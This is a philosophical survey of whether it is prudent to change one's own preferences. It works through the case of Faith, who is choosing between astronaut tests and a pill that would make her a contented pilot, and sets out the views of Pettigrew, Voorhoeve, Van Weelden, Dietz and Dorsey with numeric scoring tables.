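This illustration uses invented numbers and leaves out Faith's past preferences. Let w be the weight on her present preferences and 1 − w the weight on her later ones. If she sits the tests, her present and later selves both value the astronaut's life at 10, so this option is worth 10w + 10(1 − w) = 10. If she takes the pill, her present self values the resulting life at 0 and her later self values it at 10, so this option is worth 10(1 − w). The tests are therefore worth more for any positive w, and the two options tie only if w is 0.

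But if the pill produced a satisfied preference of strength 12, taking it would be worth 12(1 − w), which is more than 10 whenever w is below one sixth. In general, the new preference needs a strength of at least 10/(1 − w) to match the old one.

| Weight on present preferences | Sitting the tests | Pill, new preference of strength 10 | Pill, new preference of strength 12 | Strength needed for a tie |
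|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 10.8 | 11.1 |
| 1/6 | 10 | 8.3 | 10 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 1.2 | 100 |

So the weighted average gives Faith the right answer to the original question, at least for someone who accepts claim 4. But unless w is 1, a strong enough new preference will always outweigh her present ambition. Someone who thinks there is something misguided about replacing one's goals with others will want to know why it stops being misguided at 11.1 or 20.

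The comparison also relies on counting different selves for different options. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) says that when he values a future in which he adopts a child, he includes the future selves who would exist only if he adopted. For Faith, this means comparing a score from one group of selves with a score from another. Taken alone, the group that would exist if she took the pill would value the astronaut's life at 10w and the pilot's at 10(1 − w), so it would favour the pill whenever w was below one half. The other group would favour the tests by 10 to 0. The theorem about distance supports averaging within each group, but it doesn't show that we should compare the score one group gives its own future with the score the other group gives its own.

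### Where the weights come from

To give Faith's ambition serious protection, w has to be much larger than temporal neutrality would make it. Suppose Faith has 35 years left, and every day from today onwards gets the same weight. Today is one day in 12,775, so a pill that produced a preference of strength 10.001 would beat the tests. Equal weighting does break the tie, but this is hardly the verdict that Dorsey's readers had in mind.

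Pettigrew does allow larger weights. According to Burri's (2022) *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, he places few rational constraints on the weights beyond their adding up to 1, but thinks some choices are more reasonable than others. He recommends giving more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to one's present self, for instance because they share more of its memories and values. This would count against the pill, since the contented pilot would differ from today's Faith in something she cares about deeply. If her present self got a weight of 0.7 and the pilot 0.3, taking the pill would be worth only 3.

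Brink rejects this kind of weighting, discussing Parfit's version of it. An addict who gives up drugs, or a neo-Nazi who becomes tolerant, may change so much that his later self would get little weight. The more thorough the improvement, the less prudential reason he would then have to make it. Brink also argues that a later self can be closely connected to an earlier one without resembling it, as long as the person helped to bring about the change. Faith would have chosen the pill herself, so on this account it's not obvious that she would be only weakly connected to her later self.

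Burri's own objection concerns Fernando, who can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do this now, but knows that once he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should follow his present values. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will later want to give to charity. Giving more weight to selves closer to her present one would favour the portraits, but Burri thinks it at least reasonable to say that Fernanda should give more weight to her later, morally better values. Pettigrew's formula allows this too, because one can choose the weights to fit, and Burri thinks this limits how much practical guidance the theory can give.

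The same is true of Faith. Someone who already thinks that the pill is a mistake can choose a value of w that yields that verdict, and Heathwood, who thinks that it isn't, can set w to 0. The average reflects their disagreement but gives neither of them a reason to change his mind.

### The poet and the past

A person who is neutral between times should presumably be neutral about the past as well, and this could give Faith's ambition more weight. If she has wanted to be an astronaut for 15 years and has 35 left, then weighting every year equally gives her old preference a weight of 15/50, or 0.3. The pill would then have to produce a preference of strength 14.3 to match it.

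Parfit's example of the poet makes this hard to accept. In *Reasons and Persons*, he imagines that when he was young he wanted most of all to be a poet, and that he no longer has any desire to be one. It seems strange to suppose that his earlier desire gives him a reason to write poems now. Some desires lapse harmlessly because we wanted the thing only on condition that we would still want it when the time came. Parfit stipulates that his desire to be a poet was not conditional in this way.

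Giving each year's preferences equal weight produces worse results as a person gets older. Suppose a man of seventy wanted to be a poet for fifty years, but now wants equally strongly to garden and will want to for the ten years he has left. If each desire has a strength of 10, poetry scores 10 × 50/60, or 8.3, and gardening scores 1.7. Equal weighting therefore implies that he should spend his last decade writing poetry he doesn't want to write.

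In a similar example from Pettigrew, Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, but she has lost that desire and now wants to study particle physics. She is offered both on the same day. According to Burri, Pettigrew thinks we should give weight to past selves who disagree with us if we are now justly benefiting from their sacrifices. Perhaps Blandine would owe her younger self something if she were going to pay for her degree with money her younger self had saved. But on this view the past matters because of what we owe our past selves, so the poet's old wish has no special claim if nothing is owed.

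A concurrentist can excuse the poet more simply, since on that theory getting what he wants is good for him only while he still wants it. But after taking the pill, Faith will be in the poet's position. She too will have lost an ambition she once held unconditionally, and if his old wish counts for nothing, hers should count for nothing from then on. A defender of claim 4 can reply that she still has the ambition when she decides. That difference is real, but relying on it gives present preferences a special status again, which temporal neutrality was supposed to rule out.

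Dorsey also gives a variant of the case in which Faith had no earlier preference to be an astronaut, so we can consider only what she wants at the time of the decision. If taking the pill still seems a mistake, her past preferences can't be the whole explanation. They might make the mistake worse when she has them, but we still need another explanation of why it is a mistake at all.

### Hawkins on the futures themselves

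One could also give present and past preferences no weight of their own. Hawkins (2019), in *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change*, defends what she calls the future-based reasons view, which holds that a person has most prudential reason to choose the possible future that contains the greatest net welfare for her. On this view, what is good for her in that future depends on what she and the world are like then, not on what she wants for it now.

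Hawkins says that this rules out the usual desire theories, which let a person's present desires help determine what will be good for her later. It leaves room for hedonism, for lists of objective goods, and for theories that say a thing is good for someone if she appreciates it when she has it. A theory of the last kind would presumably imply that either career would be equally good for Faith, because she would appreciate either one equally.

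The view gives a plausible answer in the case of Sharon, a painter who suffers from recurrent depression. She sees her illness as something she must accept in return for her gift, and is even rather proud of it. A medication would end the depression, but it would also change her personality so that she gave up painting. She would find other work just as fulfilling, form lasting relationships, and be glad she had taken it. She does not now want to change. Hawkins thinks the medication would nevertheless be good for her, and her example is a strong argument against judging by present preferences alone.

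Hawkins is much less comfortable with the case of Chloe, whose life is going fairly well. A scientist offers Chloe a procedure that would erase her beliefs, memories and values, and give her the personality most likely to flourish. Her new life would go much better, so on the future-based view she should accept. Like most people, Hawkins finds this hard to believe.

Hawkins thinks that Chloe would still be there to enjoy the new life, and appeals to Bernard Williams's case of someone who learns that his captors will erase his mind and then torture whoever is left. It makes sense for him to fear the torture, which suggests that he would survive to feel it. One might say that the procedure would nonetheless give Chloe a different self, meaning different values and a different character. But this explanation casts doubt on the verdict about Sharon, because the medication might change her in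 the same way.

Hawkins prefers to explain the difference by what a person loses in starting again. Someone who changes radically may lose her friends, her projects and her career, which take years to replace. A future that begins like this has to be very good later on to be the best option overall. Sharon, who is young and whose illness is already damaging her relationships, has much to gain, whereas Chloe would be giving up a good deal.

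This may well explain why most radical changes are bad for people. But it doesn't explain why Faith should refuse the pill, and might even be a reason to take it. If she takes it, she keeps her career and colleagues, and they suit her perfectly from then on, whereas the astronaut has to build a new life.

### Voorhoeve's dilemma

In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve argues that neither present nor later preferences can serve as the measure of how well off someone is. He is looking for a public standard of welfare that a state could use to compare its citizens without taking sides between their views of the good life. Arneson had proposed measuring each person's welfare by how far her informed and rational preferences about her own life are satisfied.

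Voorhoeve distinguishes limited preferences, which rank situations on the assumption that one's tastes and values stay the same, from extended preferences, which also rank having one set of tastes and values against having another. He thinks extended preferences matter a great deal, because being committed to a cause or a friend involves wanting to go on caring about them. A person who ranked her possible preferences only by how easy they were to satisfy would lack this commitment.

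A change only in limited preferences causes no trouble. Voorhoeve describes a hedonist who wants fish for her birthday dinner but will prefer steak when the day comes. Both before and after the change, she ranks everything by the pleasure it gives her, so we can compare the dinners by that standard. If Faith had wanted her career only for the pleasure of it, she would already be indifferent between the pill and the tests.

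Paul's extended preferences do change. He is an artist who could go to art school and become a struggling painter, or go to business school, acquire a banker's values and succeed. Voorhoeve scores each outcome from 0, for the one Paul considers worst, to 1, for the one he considers best. As an artist, Paul would give up life as a struggling artist for a lottery between his best and worst outcomes only if the chance of the best were at least 0.8, so he scores that life at 0.8. He scores life as a successful banker with a banker's values at 0.3, but would score it at 1 once he had those values.

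If we judge each life by the preferences Paul would have in it, becoming a banker raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. This ignores his interest in keeping the values he is committed to, and it implies that helping him abandon them would benefit him more than helping him sustain them. If we use his present preferences instead, the change makes him worse off, and we must still say so once he is a contented banker who thinks his life could not be better. Turning him back into an artist would then count as a benefit, although he would see it as a disaster. We would be imposing on the later Paul values he no longer holds.

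Pettigrew points out that people's preferences about which preferences to have often change along with the others. Someone who hopes to settle such questions by consulting these higher-order preferences therefore still has to decide which version of themselves to ask.

Voorhoeve does not think that averaging avoids the dilemma either. He considers weighting a person's preferences by how long the person holds them. Under this weighting, if Paul had an artist's values for 30 years and then a banker's for 10, evening classes in art appreciation would improve his life as a banker even if he saw no value in them. The average would still neglect part of his interest in shaping his future values and judge him partly by values he had given up. Pettigrew's formula gives the same kind of result for the original choice. With weight w on Paul's present values, becoming a banker scores 0.3w + (1 − w),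 which is more than 0.8 if w is below 2/7.

Voorhoeve suggests measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with very different values can recognise as important. The list would include broad goods, such as developing one's capacities and succeeding in one's main endeavours, and more specific ones, such as health and leisure. Given his argument about commitment, he would add the conditions that enable people to keep or develop the values they want to have. Critics usually object that such lists apply the same goods and weights to everyone, and so fail to respect each person's own view of her life. Voorhoeve replies that once extended preferences can change, no measure based on preferences fully respects that view either.

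This is a reasonable proposal for a state that has to compare its citizens. It gives Faith much less guidance, since she could have good health, use her abilities and succeed at what she was trying to do either as an astronaut or as a contented pilot. Her freedom to keep her ambition also doesn't depend on whether she decides to take the pill.

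## Whether the good is the thing wanted or the satisfied want

The methods so far all rank Faith's two possible lives, but they leave open what in the astronaut's life is good for her. It may be the career itself, which is good for her because she wants it. Or it may be getting what she wants, in which case a different career would have been just as good for her if she had wanted that one. Philosophers often state the preference theory in words that fit either answer.

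### The object view and the combo view

Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, calls the two answers the object view and the combo view, names he takes from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Suppose a person wants some state of affairs x. On the object view, x itself is good for her because she wants it. On the combo view, the good thing is the combination of her wanting x and x being the case. Both views concern what is good for her in itself, not as a means to something else.

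On the object view, being an astronaut is good for Faith because she wants to be one, but her desire isn't part of the good thing. On the combo view, the good thing is the combination of wanting to be an astronaut and being one, and being an astronaut has no value for her apart from it.

Every welfare score can still be the same on both views. Whenever Faith wants something and has it, her life contains one good on either view, and that good can be weighted by the strength of her preference. Her two options still tie at 10 on both views.

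Van Weelden thinks a theory of well-being should identify what is good for people and explain why, as well as score lives correctly. To show this, he invents a theory on which something is good for a person only if the actor William Shatner wants it for her. If Shatner wants everyone to have exactly what they want, this theory gives every life the same score as the preference theory does. The Shatner theory is still absurd, because his wishes have nothing to do with why anything is good for Faith.

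For the pill, the important difference lies in Faith's prudential ordering, her ranked list of possible goods.

| | Her ordering before the pill | Her ordering after the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Object view | Being an astronaut (10), being a pilot (0) | Being a pilot (10), being an astronaut (0) |
| Combo view | Wanting to be an astronaut and being one (10), wanting to be a pilot and being one (10) | The same |

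On the combo view, every possible preference is already on Faith's list together with its object, and the stronger the preference, the higher the pair ranks. Wanting to be a pilot and being one would have been good for her all along, and so would wanting a fine stamp collection and having one. The pill gives her one of these pairs instead of another that ranks equally high, without changing the ranking. On the object view, being a pilot has no value for Faith before she takes the pill, and it becomes the best thing on her list afterwards.

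Neither view breaks the tie by itself. If her reasons follow her welfare score, as in claim 3, the two options are equally good choices on both views. The object view could help her choose only if her reasons came from the particular things on her list.

### Participants and spectators

The first thorough treatment of the distinction was a debate about morality. In *Value Based on Preferences*, Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996) disagree about how to understand preference utilitarianism, which bases all intrinsic value on people's preferences. Österberg locates value in the satisfaction of preferences, and Rabinowicz locates it in the things preferred. A shorter version in Swedish, *Värde grundat på preferens* (Rabinowicz 1996), illustrates the difference with a rainforest. If we want it to survive for its own sake, the valuable thing could be either that we get our way or that the forest survives.

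Rabinowicz connects each answer with a picture of the ideal utilitarian, as a spectator or as a participant. The spectator steps back from everyone's concerns, including her own, and wishes people well without necessarily wanting what they want, so she naturally values the satisfaction of their preferences. The participant imagines herself in other people's lives and adopts their preferences, so she comes to value the forest as they do.

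McNaughton and Garrard (1996) find the first connection hard to follow. They ask why someone so detached that rainforests no longer matter to her should still care that people get what they want. They suggest a simpler source for Österberg's view. Utilitarians think that what matters is how well people fare, and if faring well is having one's preferences satisfied, then preference satisfaction is what matters.

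The two pictures also give limited help with Faith's case. A spectator could be equally pleased with either option. A participant who took on Faith's present desires would want her to go into space, but one who took on the contented pilot's would want her to stay on Earth. The participant model therefore supports the tests only if we have already decided to give priority to Faith's present desires.

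Rabinowicz also argues that when a choice affects nobody else, and the person choosing is well informed and has thought it through, the values a moral theory tells her to promote should match her own goals. Suppose she wants to understand relativity out of pure curiosity. On the object view, understanding relativity is valuable, but on Österberg's view only the satisfaction of her desire is, and she may not care about that at all.

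He also adapts an argument the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler used against hedonism. A person whose only preference was that her preferences be satisfied would have no preferences to satisfy. Österberg's view therefore works only if people keep caring about things that, on that view, are worthless in themselves. This is uncomfortable, but perhaps doesn't refute the view, since an account of what makes lives go well doesn't also have to be advice on what to care about.

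Rabinowicz's version of the object view is unusual, however, because he judges even imaginary situations by the preferences people actually have. If we want the rainforest to survive even in a world where nobody cares about it, then its survival would be good in that world too. Following Krister Bykvist, he compares this with the length of his umbrella, which is a metre long and would still have been a metre long if people had used "the metre" for a longer standard.

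McNaughton and Garrard object that this is no longer a theory about how well anyone's life goes, because a world without any preferences in it could still be valuable. Van Roojen (1996) shows how to make the object view a theory of welfare again, by holding that a person's good consists of the very things she wants, and that if she had wanted other things, it would have consisted of those instead. This is the version that matters for prudence and the one in the table above.

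On the actualist version, whichever option Faith takes will turn out to have been right by 10 to 0, which doesn't help her choose. If she sits the tests, the pilot's preferences never exist, so by her actual preferences the pilot's life would have been worth 0. If she takes the pill, she actually has the pilot's preferences from then on, and by those the astronaut's life would have been worth 0. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, reports a worse result from Eden Lin. If we judge a merely possible life by a person's actual desires, we may have to say that she would have been well off in a world where every desire she had there was frustrated.

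### Whether the combo view is subjective

Many people accept a preference theory because they think a person's good should depend on what she cares about. Van Weelden argues that only the object view respects this idea. His example is Evangeline, who wants to meet William Shatner.

He prefers to call a theory subjective if it allows a person to make something good for herself by caring about it. On the object view, Evangeline makes meeting Shatner good for her by wanting it, and the meeting would otherwise have no value for her. On the combo view, the meeting has no value of its own even when she wants it. The combination of wanting the meeting and having it is good for her, but that combination would be good for her whatever she thought of it, so her desire is part of a good thing but doesn't make anything good.

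The philosopher Wayne Sumner defined subjective theories differently, as those on which nothing can be good for a person unless she has a favourable attitude towards it. Van Weelden argues that the combo view fails this test too. Evangeline may long to meet Shatner but be indifferent to the combination of longing to meet him and meeting him. A combo theorist could also require her to want her desire to be satisfied. But then the satisfaction of that second desire would need a third desire to make it good, and so on without end.

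Van Weelden concludes that the combo view is really an objective theory with a single item on its list, the satisfaction of desires. For example, before Faith takes the pill, she may be appalled by the prospect of wanting to be a pilot and being one, but on the combo view that future would be just as good for her as the one she longs for.

A combo theorist could accept the label "objective" and keep the theory, but a reviewer of Van Weelden's paper noticed that it then becomes natural to ask why the list of objective goods has only one item. Still, the argument will persuade only those who already wanted a subjective theory, and Van Weelden himself thinks such theories leave something out. In *The Disjunctive Hybrid Theory of Prudential Value* (2017), he argues that a thing can be good for someone either because she cares about it or because it has a value that doesn't depend on her attitudes.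 He uses the object view only for the first part of this theory.

### The case for the combo view

Heathwood accepted the combo view as a defender of the preference theory, and Bradley, who rejects the theory, also thinks the view is the best way to understand it.

According to Van Weelden, one likely reason for the appeal of locating the good in the satisfied want is the principle that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on what it is like in itself. Being an astronaut is the same state of affairs whether or not Faith wants it. If the principle is true, a pill that changes only her desires can't make being an astronaut worthless to her. The principle does allow the good to be the combination of being an astronaut and wanting to be one, because her desire is part of that combination.

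Van Weelden replies that the principle is least plausible for what is good for someone. When we say that something is good *for Faith*, we are already relating it to her, so it's no surprise if her attitudes affect its value. Rabinowicz replies by distinguishing the features for which people value a thing from whatever gives those features their value. Faith wants to be an astronaut because of what spaceflight is like, including the weightlessness and the view of the Earth. She can explain this without mentioning her own desires, but they can still be what makes those features matter.

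Both the combo view and the object view can account for the timing of desires. In another of Van Weelden's examples, Elon wants humans to colonise Mars but has lost the desire by the time they do. It would be strange if the colony were good for him then. A concurrentist combo view avoids this result, and so does a concurrentist object view, which counts a thing as good for someone only if he wants it when it comes about. The scoring in Faith's case is therefore compatible with either view.

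In *Two Kinds of Desire Theory of Well-Being* (2022), Lin also treats the object view and the combo view as two kinds of theory rather than two wordings of the same one. A preference theorist therefore has to choose between them, and the consequences of that choice are easiest to see when someone could acquire an entirely new preference.

### The value of creating satisfied preferences

If the combo view is right, a new satisfied preference is a gain, just as a new pleasure is a gain for a hedonist. Dietz calls this the proactive view. He contrasts it with the reactive view, on which we benefit people only by satisfying preferences they already have. Brian Barry drew the same distinction in 1989 in reply to Rawls's complaint about abandoning loyalties. He argued that the good lies in satisfying the wants a person actually has, which gives her no reason to acquire new ones.

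The proactive view has some attractive results. Heathwood points out that introducing a friend to a hobby or a dish she will come to love seems to do her good. Dietz adds that death is usually bad for a newborn baby, who has no desires about the decades ahead. The proactive view can explain this by saying that the baby loses desires it would have acquired and satisfied, whereas on the reactive view it's hard to see what the baby loses.

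Other cases are much less attractive. Christoph Fehige imagines painting the tree nearest to Sydney Opera House red and giving Kate a pill that makes her want it to be red. This doesn't seem to do Kate a favour. Parfit imagines a drug whose only effect is to make a person wake every morning with a strong desire for another dose, which is always at hand. Suppose satisfying this desire adds only a thousandth of a point each day. Over the 12,775 days Faith has left, the drug would add about 12.8 points to her score, which is more than either career is worth to her.

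In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke takes this to its limit with a "preference adjustment machine", which deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and makes her want, as strongly as possible, whatever happens to be the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she will passionately want it to be even. Most people strongly prefer not to undergo such treatment, but Zinke answers that the machine could remove that preference first. She is writing about preference utilitarianism, which seems to require us to plug everyone in, but a person considering only her own combo-view score would have the same reason to use the machine.

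The object view doesn't automatically avoid these results. Once Kate wants the tree to be red, its being red is good for her on the object view as well, and her score rises by the same amount. But on this view the pill hasn't brought about anything that was already good for her, so an object theorist can more naturally deny that she has gained anything. To deny it, the theorist would have to calculate the scores differently.

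Dietz argues that every way of doing this has drawbacks. In his main example, someone hypnotises a woman into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*. The hypnosis may not benefit her, but once she wants the book, getting it surely does her good. A bystander who knew about the hypnosis but couldn't prevent it would also do her good by ordering the book in advance. So the new desire can't simply be irrelevant to what is good for her.

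Ignoring desires that have the wrong kind of cause, such as hypnosis or a pill, would mean that the book would never benefit her, and that Faith, if she took the pill, would get nothing from thirty happy years as a pilot. Desires with the right kind of cause would also still count, so people would gain by acquiring as many easily satisfied ones as they could.

Dietz thinks the most promising repair is to make benefits relative to whoever is assessing them. A person whose present choice determines whether a desire will exist would not count that desire, but everyone else would. While deciding whether to take the pill, Faith would ignore the pilot's preference. A colleague with no influence over her decision would count that preference in full and find the two lives equally good. Faith would agree with the colleague as soon as she had swallowed the pill. Dietz finds it very odd that the facts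 about how well a life goes would depend on who is assessing it and when.

### Counting only frustration

Fehige's antifrustrationism is a more radical way to deny that Kate gains anything. On this view, a frustrated preference is bad for a person, but a satisfied one is never good for her in itself. The philosopher Peter Singer compares this to an account book in which creating a preference enters a debt and satisfying it only clears the debt. Kate's pill creates a debt and the paint clears it, so she ends up no better or worse off than before.

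On this view, Faith's welfare score W equals −F, where F is the total strength of her frustrated preferences. If she becomes an astronaut, she has what she wants, so F is 0. If she takes the pill, it removes her old preference and she has what she then wants, so F is again 0. So W(tests) = W(pill) = 0, and by claim 3 her reasons for the two options are equally strong. Neutrality still holds, although satisfied preferences no longer add to her score.

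The next table compares this scoring with the usual one, in which satisfaction counts as much as frustration. Failing the tests would leave Faith with a frustrated preference of strength 10.

| Faith's option | Usual score | Score if only frustration counts |
|---|---|---|
| Becomes an astronaut for certain | 10 | 0 |
| Takes the pill | 10 | 0 |
| Takes a pill that produces a preference of strength 12 | 12 | 0 |
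| Takes a pill that removes her ambition and replaces it with nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Sits the tests with an even chance of failing | 0 | −5 |

Antifrustrationism avoids the objectionable result that a stronger new preference makes the pill the better choice, and neither Parfit's drug nor Zinke's machine can raise anyone's score above 0. But the view is extremely pessimistic. It implies that a life in which someone gets everything she wants is no better for her than never having been born, and that a life with a single frustrated desire is worse than that. Fehige accepts this, though few others have.

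Dietz also doubts that antifrustrationism captures what attracts people to the reactive view, which is the idea that a person's good depends on the things she cares about. Antifrustrationism instead makes her good depend on avoiding the state of wanting something and not having it, whether or not she minds being in that state. In this respect it resembles the combo view, except that its list contains one bad thing rather than one good thing.

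It also leads to worse advice for Faith than the usual scoring does once there is any risk. If her probability of failing the tests is q, sitting them scores −10q, while a pill certain to work scores 0. Prudence would then require her to take the pill however small q was, and a pill that left her with no ambition at all would score just as well.

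## Reasons drawn from goods instead of total well-being

Antifrustrationism changed how satisfied preferences count towards Faith's welfare score, but her two options still tied. Dorsey does not change the scores, but denies that Faith's reasons follow from them. Dietz calls this a "purely practical theory" because it changes only the account of what people have reason to do, not the account of well-being.

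Dorsey proposed the solution in *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* and later built it into a general theory in *A Theory of Prudence* (Dorsey 2021). The book examines a traditional view of prudence, which Brown breaks into four claims: there are prudential requirements, they tell a person to maximise something, the thing to maximise is welfare, and the welfare that counts is that of her whole life. Dorsey rejects only the third claim. He still thinks prudence requires a person to do what she has most prudential reason to do, rather than settle for something good enough, and that it is neutral between the times of her life.

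### Prudential orderings

A person's prudential ordering ranks the things that would be good for her at a given time if they came about. In Yu's example, if someone wants apples and oranges, the preference theory puts both in her ordering, with apples higher if she wants them more. Her welfare score also depends on whether she has any fruit, which the ordering doesn't show.

Dorsey argues that the main purpose of a theory of what is good for people is to supply these orderings. Judging how well someone's life is going is secondary, and depends on first knowing which items on her list she has.

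According to hedonism, the list of goods contains every pleasure a person could have, ranked by size, and stays the same throughout her life. A drug might help her get some of those pleasures or make her miss others, but it couldn't change the list. According to a preference theory, the list can change whenever her preferences do, and Faith's pill would change her list permanently.

Dorsey holds in the book that nothing is good for a person unless she values it, and that to value something is to believe, under certain ideal conditions, that it is good for her. The Faith problem doesn't depend on this detail, because a list of what she wants, ranked by how strongly she wants it, is enough to set it up.

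### From goods to reasons

Dorsey calls claim 3, that prudential reasons are score-based, "Scoreism". Heathwood's formulation adds that a person has a prudential reason to do something if and only if, and because, her welfare score in the outcome would be positive.

Dorsey's alternative is "Goodsism", the view that prudential reasons are based on goods. Heathwood suggests that its core claim is that a person has a prudential reason to do something if and only if it would bring about something on a relevant prudential ordering of hers, and that the higher that thing ranks, the stronger the reason.

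For most decisions it doesn't matter which view is right. If Faith wants fish for dinner with a strength of 3 and steak with a strength of 2, fish ranks higher in her ordering and would also give her the higher score. Frugé (2022), in *Review of Dale Dorsey's A Theory of Prudence*, points out that the two views lead to different choices only when someone is deciding whether to change what she values.

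Dorsey's central claim about those cases is that goods give a person reason to bring them about, but no reason to make something good that wasn't good before. In a passage Yu quotes, Dorsey writes that taking the pill "simply grants the status of good to particular states of affairs". Someone who does this isn't responding to any fact about what is good for her.

Whether that is true of Faith depends on whether the good is the thing she wants (the object view) or the combination of wanting it and having it (the combo view). Combining these views with the two accounts of reasons gives four possible theories. The numbers show how strong her reason for each option would be.

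| | Object view | Combo view |
|---|---|---|
| Score-based reasons | Tests 10, pill 10 | Tests 10, pill 10 |
| Goods-based reasons | Tests 10, pill 0 | Tests 10, pill 10 |

The top row contains the familiar tie. Faith's score is 10 for either life on both views, and score-based reasons simply copy the scores.

Goods-based reasons also tie on the combo view, because both combinations are on Faith's list at 10 before she decides. As with hedonism, the list is fixed, and the pill is just one way of getting something on it. The pill doesn't make anything good that wasn't good already, so Dorsey's claim gives no objection to taking it.

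Only the combination of goods-based reasons and the object view favours the tests. On Faith's present list, being an astronaut has a value of 10 and being a pilot doesn't appear. The tests would make her an astronaut, while the pill would leave her a pilot and then add being a pilot to her list. On this theory, claim 3 is false and the other three are true, which is what Dorsey set out to show.

Yu leaves open whether Dorsey needs the object view, since a combo theorist might limit the list to combinations that involve a preference Faith has now. The list would then exclude the combination of wanting to be a pilot and being one. But the theorist would have to explain why that combination has no value for her, when it contains a satisfied preference just as strong as the one she has now. The natural explanation is that she doesn't now want to be a pilot. That makes the combination's value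 depend on what she now wants, which is the idea behind the object view.

Dorsey also has to defend the object view against the principle that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on what it is like in itself. In *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* he disputes the principle, but adds that he could accept it, call the value of being an astronaut "final" instead of intrinsic, and say that reasons come from final value. He argues against the principle at length in the book, and Frugé finds that argument completely persuasive. Frugé is less convinced by Dorsey's further claim that depending only on a thing's inner nature isn't enough to make its value intrinsic, but the object view doesn't need that claim.

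### When the pill would leave her better off

If the pill would produce a preference of strength 12, score-based reasons favour it by 12 to 10. Goods-based reasons with the object view still give 10 for the tests and 0 for the pill, because being a pilot isn't on her present list. The result would be the same if the new preference had a strength of 20 or 1,000.

This avoids a difficulty with Pettigrew's weighted average, which implies that replacing an ambition is not a mistake if the new preference is strong enough. Anyone who thinks something is misguided about the replacement itself has reason to reject that threshold.

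The problem is that prudence now requires Faith to choose the life in which she would be worse off, which Heathwood calls a "paradoxical divorce between prudence and welfare". Dorsey can reply that the additional welfare would come from a preference she has no reason to acquire. But he accepts that it would be real welfare, and it would be hers. One may feel that her ambition deserves some protection when the difference is 2 points, but when it is 990, it's hard to see how advice to sit the tests is still about her self-interest.

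Dietz thinks a purely practical theory has the same problems he found in theories that don't count newly created desires as a benefit. But it avoids some of the strangeness of his own preferred solution, on which how well a life goes depends on who assesses it. On Dorsey's theory, everyone can agree about Faith's welfare and only the reasons differ, which is less strange because people's reasons often depend on what they are in a position to choose. For example, once the hypnotised woman wants *The Song of Roland*, the book is in her ordering and she has a reason to buy it, even if nothing about the book gave her a reason to undergo the hypnosis.

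### One choice and two acts

Dorsey holds that changing one's future ordering, as the pill does, is "aprudent" rather than imprudent, meaning that prudential reasons can't count for or against it.

In a note to *Preferences and Prudential Reasons*, Dorsey asks why Faith isn't imprudent if she takes the pill, since she then fails to do what she has most prudential reason to do. He answers that taking the pill is aprudent, but that refraining from becoming an astronaut is a separate action, which is imprudent.

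We sometimes assess one choice under two descriptions. When a man drives home drunk, we don't object to his getting himself home, but we do object to his endangering other people. So Faith's making a single choice doesn't by itself show that Dorsey is wrong to distinguish two actions. The overall verdict is also clear enough, because she has no reason for one part of her choice and the other part deprives her of something worth 10.

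But it's doubtful that the pill can be aprudent once we consider its effects, because goods-based reasons depend on what an act would bring about. If the drug company pays Faith to take the pill, and the money is worth 1 to her, the pill brings about something on her present ordering, so she has a prudential reason to take it. If the pill makes her skip the tests, it also prevents something on that ordering, which presumably counts against taking it. "Aprudent" can describe only the change of preference itself, apart from the pill's other effects.

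The trouble is worse if the two actions happen on different days. Suppose Faith takes the pill on Monday and the tests are on Tuesday. Taking the pill is aprudent. By Tuesday she wants to be a pilot, and she will want to for decades whether or not she sits the tests. Being a pilot is therefore on her ordering either way, which gives her a strong reason to stay where she is. Her old ambition still counts, because Dorsey gives weight to past orderings, but 35 years of wanting to be a pilot would outweigh 15 years of it. So neither action is imprudent, although together they give her the life that Dorsey thinks it would be a mistake for her to choose.

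Dorsey could avoid this result by requiring her to think ahead on Monday, like the sophisticated chooser who refuses the pill because she predicts that she will skip the tests. That requirement seems right, but it makes taking the pill imprudent, because she can foresee that she will lose the career she wants if she takes it. Dorsey would keep his verdict about Faith's choice but have to give up the claim that taking the pill is beyond criticism.

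The label may still fit someone who would lose nothing by changing. If Faith had permanently failed the tests, taking the pill would not deprive her of anything she could otherwise have had. On Dorsey's theory, she would then have no prudential reason to refuse it, and she would have one to take it only if it would bring her something else she already wants.

Frugé thinks the theory goes too far in treating all such changes this way. He imagines someone who neither values nor disvalues gardening, realises that her life would be better if she came to value it, and tries to do so. He finds this perfectly prudent, and thinks many people acquire hobbies in roughly this way. She also isn't abandoning anything. Yet gardening isn't good for her when she decides, because she doesn't yet value it, so on Goodsism it can't support her decision.

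Frugé sees more merit in the theory when people give up what they care about for something easier. Even there, he thinks Dorsey could often do without the theory, since the new preferences may be a form of cognitive dissonance and may not reflect what the person really values. This is plausible for someone who decides after a rejection that she never wanted the job. But it doesn't help with Faith, because we have assumed the pill gives her a preference of the kind that matters to well-being.

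### Whether a score is worth anything

Dorsey argues that goods-based reasons have independent support and weren't devised just to get the right answer about Faith. As Heathwood reports the argument, what a person has prudential reason to do should be linked to what is valuable for her. Becoming an astronaut is valuable for Faith, but a welfare score isn't valuable in itself because it is just a number.

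Dorsey supports this with an analogy. We could give people a score for morality too, but nobody is bound to maximise it. Suppose the score went up every time someone kept a promise. A woman could raise hers by promising a thousand acquaintances that she would eat breakfast tomorrow, and then eating it. She ought to keep the promises she has made, but she has no duty to make more just so that she can keep them. In the same way, perhaps, Faith has reason to get what she wants but no reason to acquire new wants just because she could easily satisfy them.

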